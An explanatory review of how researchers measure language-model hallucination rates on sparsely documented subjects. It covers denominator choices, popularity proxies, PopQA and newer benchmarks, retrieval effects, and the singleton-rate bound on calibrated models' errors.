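# Hallucination Rates of Language Models on Sparsely Documented Places, Entities and Small Communities

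## What a hallucination rate measures and what makes a subject obscure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about famous subjects more reliably than questions about obscure ones. A model often gives a fluent but false answer when asked about a small town, a minor novelist or a neighbourhood café. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, and for several years they have tried to measure how often models give them.

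A model asked whether there are hot springs at Weldborough can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or decline by saying that it does not know. The correct answer is no, because Weldborough, a former tin-mining village in north-east Tasmania, has never had any. Saueurs (2026) reported in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that a tour operator's site had listed "Weldborough Hot Springs" among the best in Tasmania, in an article that an outside marketing firm had produced with AI. The owner of a nearby pub said that a group of 24 drivers had made a detour to find them.

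### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong, for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers involved. Declining to answer, or abstention, is a separate outcome.

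The two are harder to tell apart when a model hedges. Suppose it replies that it thinks Weldborough has hot springs but is not sure. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which describes a test of 4,326 short factual questions, grades a wrong answer as incorrect however much the model hedges. *HalluScore* (2026) classes the same reply as an error but not a hallucination, because the model has not presented the claim as fact. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) give their grader an example in which a model says it does not know but then offers two candidate names, and they mark it as not attempted.

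Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The distinction matters for obscure subjects because "I don't know" is often the best reply a model can give, and a study that counts it as an error makes a cautious model look as bad as one that invents answers.

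A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state without looking anything up. The name comes from the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A closed-book test measures only this knowledge, by giving the model the question and nothing else. With retrieval, a search program first fetches documents, often from the web, and gives them to the model along with the question. A closed-book error about Weldborough reflects what the model did or did not learn in training, while an error made with web search may come from a bad page, such as the article the tour operator later deleted.

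Even a closed-book error does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues propose rephrasing the question about ten times without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it the first time. If none does, the fact is probably missing or inaccessible, and they call the error a confabulation. Most published rates combine both kinds of error because they come from asking each question in only one form.

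### What to divide by

A hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines the other 30. The 30 wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 43% of the 70 it attempted, and 50% of the 60 it did not answer correctly. Researchers have published all three fractions as the "hallucination rate".

The share of all questions that the model answers falsely is the chance that a user who asks something gets a falsehood. The share of attempted questions answered falsely shows how far to distrust an answer the model gives. False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often the model makes something up when it does not have the answer. OpenAI uses the first rate, *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses the second to check whether a model has any knowledge of an entity, and Jackson and colleagues use the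 third. The table gives all three rates for the imagined model and for two real ones, for which OpenAI published the split of right, wrong and declined answers on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined example | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
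| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The two OpenAI models answer about the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini almost never declines to answer. The gap between their hallucination rates is 49, 22 or 65 percentage points, depending on the denominator.

A gap in hallucination rates can also disappear when only attempted answers are counted. In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, about three times as high. Leaving aside partly correct answers, these figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and about 49 for GPT-5, which for both models is a little over half of the answers they attempted. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined more often, and the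 answers it did give were no more reliable.

Readers and writers easily lose track of which total the rate is a share of. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, explained the same rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to more than 100%. If the 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

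The choice of denominator is simpler for subjects that do not exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about invented terms and events, count every substantive answer as a hallucination, and divide by all queries. Dividing by attempted answers would always yield 100%.

Lists need their own rate because a model asked for ten restaurants can name seven real ones and invent three in the same reply. The usual measure is the number of invented items divided by the number of items named, but papers count those items differently. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) counts each distinct name once, while *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) counts every mention. Suppose ten replies each list the same nine real cafés plus one invented café, a different one each time. Invented cafés then make up 10% of the mentions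 but 53% of the distinct names (10 out of 19). Neither rate accounts for real cafés that the model left out.

### Measuring how well documented a subject is

The amount people have written about a subject drops steeply after a few very famous ones, then stays low and nearly flat across an enormous number of others, known as the long tail. *Web2Wiki* (2025) found that 80% of the links from the wider web into English Wikipedia go to 9% of its articles. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) sorted Wikipedia's subjects by how often its text mentions them and put 99.7% of them outside the most-mentioned group. Both figures cover only subjects on Wikipedia, and most cafés, chapels and village halls would not qualify for an article.

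Researchers cannot directly observe how well documented a subject is, so they use proxies. The most common is Wikipedia page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used them for its PopQA question set because they are easy to look up, whereas counting mentions across billions of words takes heavy computation and may give noisy results. However, page views can be low even for a subject with a long article, because they measure how often people read the article rather than how much text a model can learn from.

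Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested page views as a stand-in for how often a model's training text mentions a place. They used OLMo, a family of models whose entire training corpus, some 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), is public. For 400 locations, the rank correlation between page views and mentions in the corpus was 0.826, where 1 means that both put the places in the same order and 0 means no relation. These were the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned locations in a larger sample, so a measure that only told the two groups apart, ordering places at random within each, would already score 0.75. Among the 200 least-mentioned locations, the correlation was -0.022. On this evidence, page views can distinguish widely mentioned places from rarely mentioned ones, but are useless for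 ranking the rarely mentioned ones. This may be partly because the mention counts are unreliable, since a few stray matches can reorder places that the corpus hardly mentions.

Searching a corpus for an exact name returns irrelevant matches and misses indirect mentions. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the football team and the animal, but misses sentences that call the city only "his hometown". Gottesman and colleagues labelled the mentions in English Wikipedia by what they refer to, and used the labels to retrieve passages about a given subject. At least 97% of the retrieved passages were relevant, compared with as low as 27% for a plain search that ignored capitals and accepted alternative names. Both problems affect small places, many of which share a name with somewhere larger. Exact matching also requires access to the corpus, which most AI companies keep private.

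A count of mentions also doesn't show what the text says about a subject. A village can appear in a thousand bus timetables without one sentence about its springs. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages naming both the subject and the answer tracked a model's accuracy better than page views did. They showed this mainly on a small model they had trained only on Wikipedia.

Links can also be used to estimate how well known a subject is. EntityQuestions, an older question set, ranks subjects by the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks pointing to them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, count how many facts in a graph of 432,562 have a given entity as their answer. Hyperlink counts miss repeated mentions because Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article. Counting facts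 by their answers favours broad categories. For example, "Tasmania" is the answer to far more questions about where things are than "Weldborough" is.

Most shops and restaurants lack articles, so Chen and colleagues use the number of Yelp reviews and the number of visits, estimated from the phones of people who agreed to share their location. Reviews exist only for the kinds of places that customers rate, and only where people use Yelp. Visit counts measure how many people go to a place rather than how much is written about it, and a busy canteen may have left no trace online. The phone panel also covers some areas better than others, which the researchers correct for with census weights. Chen and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that restaurants in some affluent, walkable neighbourhoods may likewise be familiar to residents but barely documented on the web.

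All of these measures can miss a village, even if its few hundred residents could immediately say whether it has a hot spring. A village without an article has no page views or incoming links. If it shares its name with a city, the corpus count reflects mentions of the city. It may also have no businesses that anyone reviews and too few phones to appear in a panel.

### Averages and answer keys

Most published scores are averages over a whole question set, so they depend on how many of the questions are obscure. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, GPT-3 answered 35% of some 14,000 questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-read subjects. They had built the set to include such subjects because they found that popular ones dominated existing tests. When a set contains few obscure questions, a model's answers to them barely affect its score. If 95 questions in 100 concern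 well-known subjects and a model gets 90% of those right, its overall accuracy is 86.5% if it gets one of the other five right and 85.5% if it gets none.

The same caution applies to recent scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists a very low hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon, 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. But the questions cover professional fields such as law, health and software, and when Jackson and colleagues introduced the test, they warned that many of its sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. The score does not measure how the model does on Tasmanian villages.

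Checking a model's answers requires an answer key, or ground truth, which is hardest to make where documents are scarcest. For SimpleQA, OpenAI kept a question only if two people, working independently, found the same answer on the web. After a third person checked a sample of 1,000 questions, OpenAI estimated that about 3% were still faulty. This method works when the answer is on the web, preferably in more than one place. *LocalBench* (2025), a test about American counties, draws on official statistics, local news and Reddit forums. The census covers every county, but some counties lack a local newspaper or an active Reddit forum.

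Pitenin built an answer key for cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali by querying Google's listings over a grid and subdividing any cell that returned the maximum of 20 results. The list held 4,776 venues. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, funded and ran the study. Software then matched the names in the models' answers to the names on the list, but its early mistakes disproportionately affected venues missing from Foursquare, an open database of places. A Foursquare listing seemed to raise a venue's odds of recommendation by 70%, but this effect disappeared after Pitenin corrected the mistakes.

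An incomplete answer key distorts results more when a study is counting inventions. Chen and colleagues treat a restaurant as invented if its name matches nothing in a database compiled in 2024, so a real café missing from the database counts as a hallucination. Such gaps are most likely in thinly documented neighbourhoods, so they raise the measured rate where the researchers expect models to do worst. When they matched the names again to listings from 2026, the ranking of neighbourhoods by hallucination rate barely changed (a correlation of 0.986). This largely resolves the concern about newly opened restaurants, but a real café missing from both sources still counts as invented.

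## Questions about little-read Wikipedia subjects (PopQA)

Researchers still test language models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues released in December 2022 with *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Its subjects range from the very famous to people and films whose Wikipedia pages almost nobody opens, so researchers can use it to measure how accuracy changes with a subject's popularity. The paper tested ten models that are now obsolete, but newer studies have confirmed some of its findings and revised others.

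### How a database entry becomes a question

Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. One triple links the film *Black* to Sanjay Leela Bhansali through the relation "director". Mallen and colleagues wrote a question template for each of 16 relations, among them occupation, place of birth, genre, author, country and capital. The template for directors turns the triple about *Black* into "Who was the director of Black?" A reply is correct if it contains, word for word, any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation. The researchers measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

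Drawing triples at random would have produced almost only obscure subjects, so the researchers favoured familiar names. They measured how often each name appeared in an 800-megabyte sample of web text and kept the triple only if that frequency, f, exceeded exp(8R − 6), where R is a random number between 0 and 1. If f is a simple count, a name that appeared once had a 75% chance of being kept, and a name that appeared eight times was certain to be. A name that never appeared was always excluded, because the threshold is always above zero. They stopped adding triples to a relation once it had 2,000.

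### Accuracy by popularity

Mallen and colleagues tested eight open models, with 1.3 billion to 20 billion parameters, and two versions of the much larger GPT-3. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the better version of GPT-3 scored 19%, only three or four points above the GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, which scored 15% and 16%. On the other 10,000 or so questions, the published averages imply scores of about 41% for GPT-3 and 29% for the larger GPT-Neo, so the extra size mostly improved knowledge of popular subjects.

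The link between popularity and accuracy was also stronger in larger models. The researchers correlated the logarithm of page views, which counts each tenfold increase equally, with whether the model answered correctly. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo, probably because the small model missed most questions about popular subjects too. A correlation of 0.4 still leaves many popular subjects that the model gets wrong and many obscure ones that it gets right.

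Some of the correct answers were guesses. Models did well on "country" questions however obscure the subject, because a name often gives away the country. This kind of guess can also be wrong. When asked which country Pierre is in, GPT-3 answered France, but the question was about the city in South Dakota. When asked for a colour, models tended to pick a common one such as red. In EntityQuestions, a dataset also used in the study, some questions contain their own answers, such as one asking for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. Directors, authors and occupations are harder to guess, and accuracy on those questions was lower and depended more on the subject's popularity.

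A person might have made the same mistake, since PopQA gives only the name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found the same ambiguity in about 12% of the obscure Wikidata questions in an early version of a newer test. For example, "In what year was Putnam founded?" has no single answer unless the question says which Putnam. Li also checked Wikidata against the web and found that founding years for obscure entries were right about 95% of the time, but screenwriters, one of PopQA's relations, were right only half the time. Ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers both lower a model's measured accuracy. Ambiguity probably lowers it most for obscure subjects, which are more likely to share a name with something better known.

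PopQA also measures accuracy rather than hallucination. The prompt did not invite the model to decline, and any reply without the right answer counted as an error. Asked for the genre of *Unknown*, a fantasy magazine, GPT-3 replied that "Unknown" was not a specific genre of music and began listing what else it could refer to. That is closer to asking for clarification than to inventing a fact, but it scored the same as naming the wrong genre. GPT-3 failed on 81% of questions about the least popular subjects, so it hallucinated on at most 81% of them.

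### When looking up the answer helps

Mallen and colleagues also ran the test with retrieval, giving each model one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia along with the question. They compared two search programs: BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, a neural network trained to find relevant passages. With Contriever, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. Also using Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions.

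Retrieval helped mainly on obscure subjects. On popular ones, it made little difference or did harm, because GPT-3 could often answer correctly without it and a bad paragraph could lead it to a wrong answer. Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of questions but made its answers to another 10% wrong, which accounts for the 7-point gain.

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
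|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

When retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the retrieved paragraph was usually about a different subject. For "Who was the director of Black?", Contriever returned the biography of Noel Black, an American director, and GPT-3 named him instead of the correct director, Bhansali. For a question about the singer-songwriter Michael Shelley, Contriever returned text about a mathematician of the same name. GPT-3 correctly said without retrieval that Zijah Sokolović was born in Sarajevo, but when given a page about a lung specialist called Ali Sokol, it gave Sokol's birthplace instead.

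The researchers' remedy, Adaptive Retrieval, looks things up only when the subject is obscure:

1. For each relation, try every possible popularity threshold on three quarters of the questions. Below the threshold, use the model's answer with retrieval; above it, use the answer without.
2. Keep the threshold that gives the most correct answers.
3. Apply it to the remaining quarter, repeat the whole procedure with 100 random splits, and average the results.

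Each relation needs its own threshold because a model may correctly name the countries of quite obscure places but the directors of only famous films. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that handled every question the same way. It used Contriever for obscure subjects and had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering questions about popular ones. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they answered so few questions correctly without retrieval that using it was nearly always better.

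Adaptive Retrieval also saved money, since a retrieved paragraph makes the input longer and GPT-3's users paid by length. Answering 1,000 questions cost $0.46 without retrieval and $2.80 with BM25. Adaptive Retrieval used BM25 for only 40% of the questions, which lowered the cost to about $1.40, half the price of always retrieving. On EntityQuestions, where most subjects are obscure, it saved only 15%.

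The method depends on knowing which Wikipedia page a question is about. PopQA supplies that link, but someone who types "Black" into a chatbot does not. A café with no page would have no page views, so a system that treated missing views as zero would correctly run a search. If that search covered only Wikipedia, it would return a page about something else, as it did for Sokolović. Current chatbots can search the open web, which removes this limit but brings in less reliable pages.

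### Newer models on obscure subjects

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, scores 32% on PopQA, close to GPT-3's overall score, according to *Beyond Math and Code* (2026). Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, scores 21%. The same paper tests extra training that rewards a model for writing sentences whose names often appear together in a large body of text. Across six models, this training raised accuracy by an average of 12 points on the most popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and 7 points on the least popular quarter. Some researchers now use only PopQA's obscure subjects. *KARLA* (2026), for example, tests models on 1,399 subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week.

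For larger models, the broadest evidence is from Li, who tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The best models answered between 22% and 28% of the hardest tier correctly, and the median score was about 8%. These scores are low partly because of how Li sorted the questions. Li ran six models of increasing capability on them, and the hardest tier consists of questions that even the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong. The scores show that there are still many facts models can't recall correctly, but not how well a model does on obscure subjects in general.

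Li's results by number of Wikipedia language editions partly avoid this circularity, because that number does not depend on what any model knows. The figures are average accuracies across the models tested.

| Wikipedia editions that cover the subject | Questions asking for its name | Questions asking for its founding year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

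Accuracy on names rises sharply as subjects become better known, but accuracy on founding years does not improve beyond the middle group. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. Models did even worse on the founding years of towns and other places, where accuracy was 31 points lower than expected from the number of language editions. A town's page usually gives the date once, in its history section, and texts about its weather or sports teams leave it out. Models also tend to invent founding years, since any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess. They gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of the questions about years, compared with under 1% of those about capitals.

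Li's results suggest that increasing model size helps with little-read subjects more than Mallen and colleagues expected. Among open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added between 22 and 30 points in the three middle tiers, but only about 2 in the hardest. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions in the second-hardest tier, all of which an open model with a trillion parameters had missed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro has stored 94.5% of the facts tested from little-read pages but often fails to recall them, so storage may no longer be the main obstacle.

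Some newer models also decline more often when they lack an answer. On Li's three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 gave a false answer to 98–99% of the questions it did not get right and declined the rest. For the small GPT-5 models, the share of false answers was 3–4%. Li's score treats a refusal like a wrong answer, so declining more often can make a model look less knowledgeable. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions in the third-hardest tier, while the older model refused 15%.

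All these tests ask for one fact at a time. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, then compared the list with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. It broke down the results for three models by the number of statements Wikidata holds about the subject. Precision here is the share of a model's claims that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model listed.

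| Model | Precision, fewer than 20 statements | Precision, 50 or more | Recall, fewer than 20 statements | Recall, 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 62% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 48% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 43% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 covered less about obscure subjects, but what it wrote was slightly more reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 became less reliable as subjects became more obscure, as PopQA's results would suggest. The prompt's instruction to list only five or ten facts about less popular subjects, and none about unknown ones, may have helped GPT-5.4. Unsupported statements are not necessarily false. In the main tests, on 20 models, the documents contradicted only 7% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 44%.

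GPT-5.4 could still invent details about an obscure place. When asked about the Donald L. Conner House, a listed historic building, it named Bruce Goff as the architect and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference documents contradicted both claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right architect, address and year of construction.

### Recognising a subject and getting its details right

*KGHaluBench*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Newcastle University and the software company Sage, separately measures whether a model confuses a subject with another one and whether it gets facts about the right subject wrong, such as the date of a building. A program picks a random subject from Wikidata and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The question also gives the years of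 a person's life, or the type of any other subject, to reduce confusion between namesakes.

The program sets aside replies that decline to answer, then compares each remaining answer with the subject's Wikipedia description, using a score based 70% on similarity of meaning and 30% on shared words. An answer that scores below a fixed threshold counts as a failure to recognise the subject. If the answer passes, other models check the three facts one by one. The recognition check agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the fact check 88%, so small differences between models mean little.

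| Model | Declined, of all questions | Subject not recognised, of answers attempted | Facts wrong or missing, in answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 60% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |

Among the 25 models tested, those with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognize the subject an average of 55% of the time, compared with about 12% for the large commercial models. Errors in the details fell only from about 52% to 27%. Because the larger models usually recognized the subject, their remaining errors are harder to spot. About 40% of their answers had exactly one of the three facts wrong. These rates overstate how often models invent facts, because omitted facts also count as wrong.

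*KGHaluBench* combines page views, article length and similar measures into an estimate of difficulty, which it uses only to adjust the accuracy score. Its random draws from Wikidata's roughly 118 million entries will often land on obscure subjects, but it does not report hallucination rates by popularity, so the published figures do not show how much worse the models did on those subjects.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that newer models recognise most of the public figures in Wikidata. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the names the researchers had made up, so a model's claim to recognise someone is weak evidence that it does.

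### One researcher's biography

A checker may not know whether an unfamiliar claim about an obscure person is false or just missing from the web. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Sweden, avoided this problem in *MonperrusBench* (2026) by testing models on himself. He sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors by hand. The abstract lists 29 models, but the full results list 33.

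Thirteen of the 33 models made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4o mini made no errors in April 2025, while Gemini 3 Pro made four that November. The models invented ordinary details about the academic: a wrong birth year, a doctorate from the wrong university, nonexistent research groups, a prestigious European grant and a fondness for photography.

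The error counts depend heavily on how much each model wrote. The shortest biography, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors, and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long. Monperrus did not divide errors by the number of claims, so a model could have a count of zero because it wrote little. He also appears to have asked each model only once, so a second attempt might have changed the ranking.

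Monperrus is not a celebrity, but models probably recognize him more easily than many people with similar careers, because he has no known namesake. Li tested 140 models on 345 computer scientists and found that recognition averaged 7% for those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% for those with at least 10,000. With citations held constant, recognition was 45% for researchers with unusual names and 23% for those with common East Asian surnames. The approach would suit small communities well, since residents can check claims about their village that no document covers.

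### What PopQA leaves out

Every subject in PopQA has a Wikidata entry and a Wikipedia page with view counts, so none is undocumented. The sampling rule also excluded any name missing from the sample of web text. The newer tests have similar limits. *KGHaluBench* discards subjects with fewer than three usable facts in Wikidata. Giordano and Razniewski require a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, even for their least popular group.

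PopQA's accuracy figures can't be assumed to hold for cafés and village halls that have no Wikipedia article. Accuracy could fall well below 19% for places missing from the training data, or a model could detect that it lacks the information and decline to answer. Also, only three of PopQA's 16 relations concern places (country, capital and "capital of"), and only country makes sense for an ordinary village. Country is also the easiest relation to guess from a name, so a high score on it would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything about the village.

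## Why models miss facts that few documents state

A model that invents hot springs at Weldborough may have trained on no text about springs there, trained on one page about them without storing its content, or stored the fact but failed to retrieve it when prompted. Researchers have proposed each of these as the main reason for errors on obscure subjects. The cause affects which remedy can work, because better recall can't supply a fact that the model never stored, and training on more text about a fact may help little if the model has already stored it.

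### Counting the documents that state a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' answers with the text on which the models had trained. They used a program to label the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. They then took questions from two existing sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

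The counts were rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing useful. They also dropped every question with a count of zero because they assumed the program had missed a mention, so the study does not cover facts that no document states.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The number of documents mentioning the subject and the number mentioning the answer each correlated with accuracy across the whole set, but neither count predicted accuracy for subject-answer pairs that appeared together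 in fewer than five documents.

The researchers checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that they were easy enough for anyone who had the text. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, as did models that received the right paragraph along with the question.

To test whether the documents caused the knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document they had counted for those questions, and trained the model again from scratch. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents, while both models did similarly badly on questions that had few. The experiment is good evidence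 that documents cause knowledge of well-covered facts. It is much weaker evidence about rare facts, because the first model had learned so few of them that the deletions could not lower its accuracy much.

The paper is best known for its forecast that a model would need more than a quintillion (a billion billion) parameters to match people, or the best specialised system of the time, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over five million times as many parameters as the largest BLOOM model has. The researchers reached this figure by plotting the accuracy of BLOOM models of different sizes on these questions and extending the line. The paper's introduction gives a figure of one quadrillion, a thousandth as many. The line fitted the BLOOM models closely, but they covered only a 300-fold range of sizes, and the forecast holds only if later models learn as inefficiently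 as BLOOM did. Li found that larger open models do much better on moderately obscure questions, which suggests that the researchers were too pessimistic, as Mallen and colleagues had been about PopQA.

Another of the paper's results has held up better. The ranking of questions by number of relevant documents was similar across five collections of training text that different groups had assembled in different ways, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. A subject that one collection barely covers is usually barely covered in the others too, so another large web scrape mostly adds text about subjects that are already well covered.

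### Facts that appear exactly once

Document counts help predict when a model will lack a fact, but they don't explain why it then gives a false answer rather than none. Kalai and Vempala (2023) offered a mathematical explanation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extended it to cover questions and abstentions, and an updated version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

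The argument concerns base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. It applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from a rule or pattern the way they could work out a sum.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text.

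1. Take away any one of the 1,000 statements and check whether the other 999 also give that person's birthday. In 200 cases they do not. A new statement from the same source therefore has roughly a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday is not in the training text. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.
2. Training pushes a base model to give statements the probabilities with which they occur in real text. Since about 20% of birthday statements concern people who are new to the model, it should give such statements about 20% of its probability. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would give those birthdays 100%, when they make up only about 80% of what people write.
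3. For a person who is new to the model, nothing in the training text favours one date over another. With 365 dates to choose from, the model is right once in 365 times. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to false birthdays.

The result is a base model that gives a false birthday about 20% of the time, even though its training text contained no errors.

The 200 once-mentioned birthdays serve only to estimate how many others the text left out, and the estimate does not imply that models get those 200 wrong. A model that had memorised its training text perfectly would get all 200 right and still make errors at this rate, all of them about people it had never encountered. The rate is a share of statements rather than of people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears 50 times counts 50 times in the total.

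In the exact version, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model's minimum error rate is about 19%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 percentage points and the formula gives no useful minimum, so the 1,000 statements above are only an illustration. OpenAI also proves that some calibrated model keeps its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the minimum for all calibrated models cannot be much higher.

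δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to a set of answers and the total frequency of those answers in real text. The set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, 1/E. If the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would improve its predictions, so training that keeps improving its predictions tends to bring δ close to zero. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before its later training, and less closely afterwards. This fits the argument, although Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the kind their proof uses.

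OpenAI derives the bound from a more general result about telling true statements from false ones. The result uses a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. A calibrated model generates falsehoods at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this quiz. For birthdays missing from the training text, the model spreads its probability over so many dates that it accepts none of them, so it gets the true half of the quiz wrong. Twice that 50% error rate is 100%, so nearly everything it generates about those birthdays will be false. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the model does well on the corresponding quiz and rarely misspells a word.

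### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text does. OpenAI expects more errors where these assumptions fail. The last assumption fails when someone asks only about small places such as villages. That person asks about missing facts far more often than the assumption implies, so the error rate on those questions could be well above the singleton rate.

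The proof also assumes that facts are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to another. When one fact does give a clue to another, the error rate can be lower. In PopQA, for example, models often guessed the right country from a place's name alone.

Kalai and colleagues suggest obituaries and town meeting notes as places where facts appear only once. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. These are illustrations rather than counts from a real corpus, but they suggest that the bound would apply to much of what people write about a small community.

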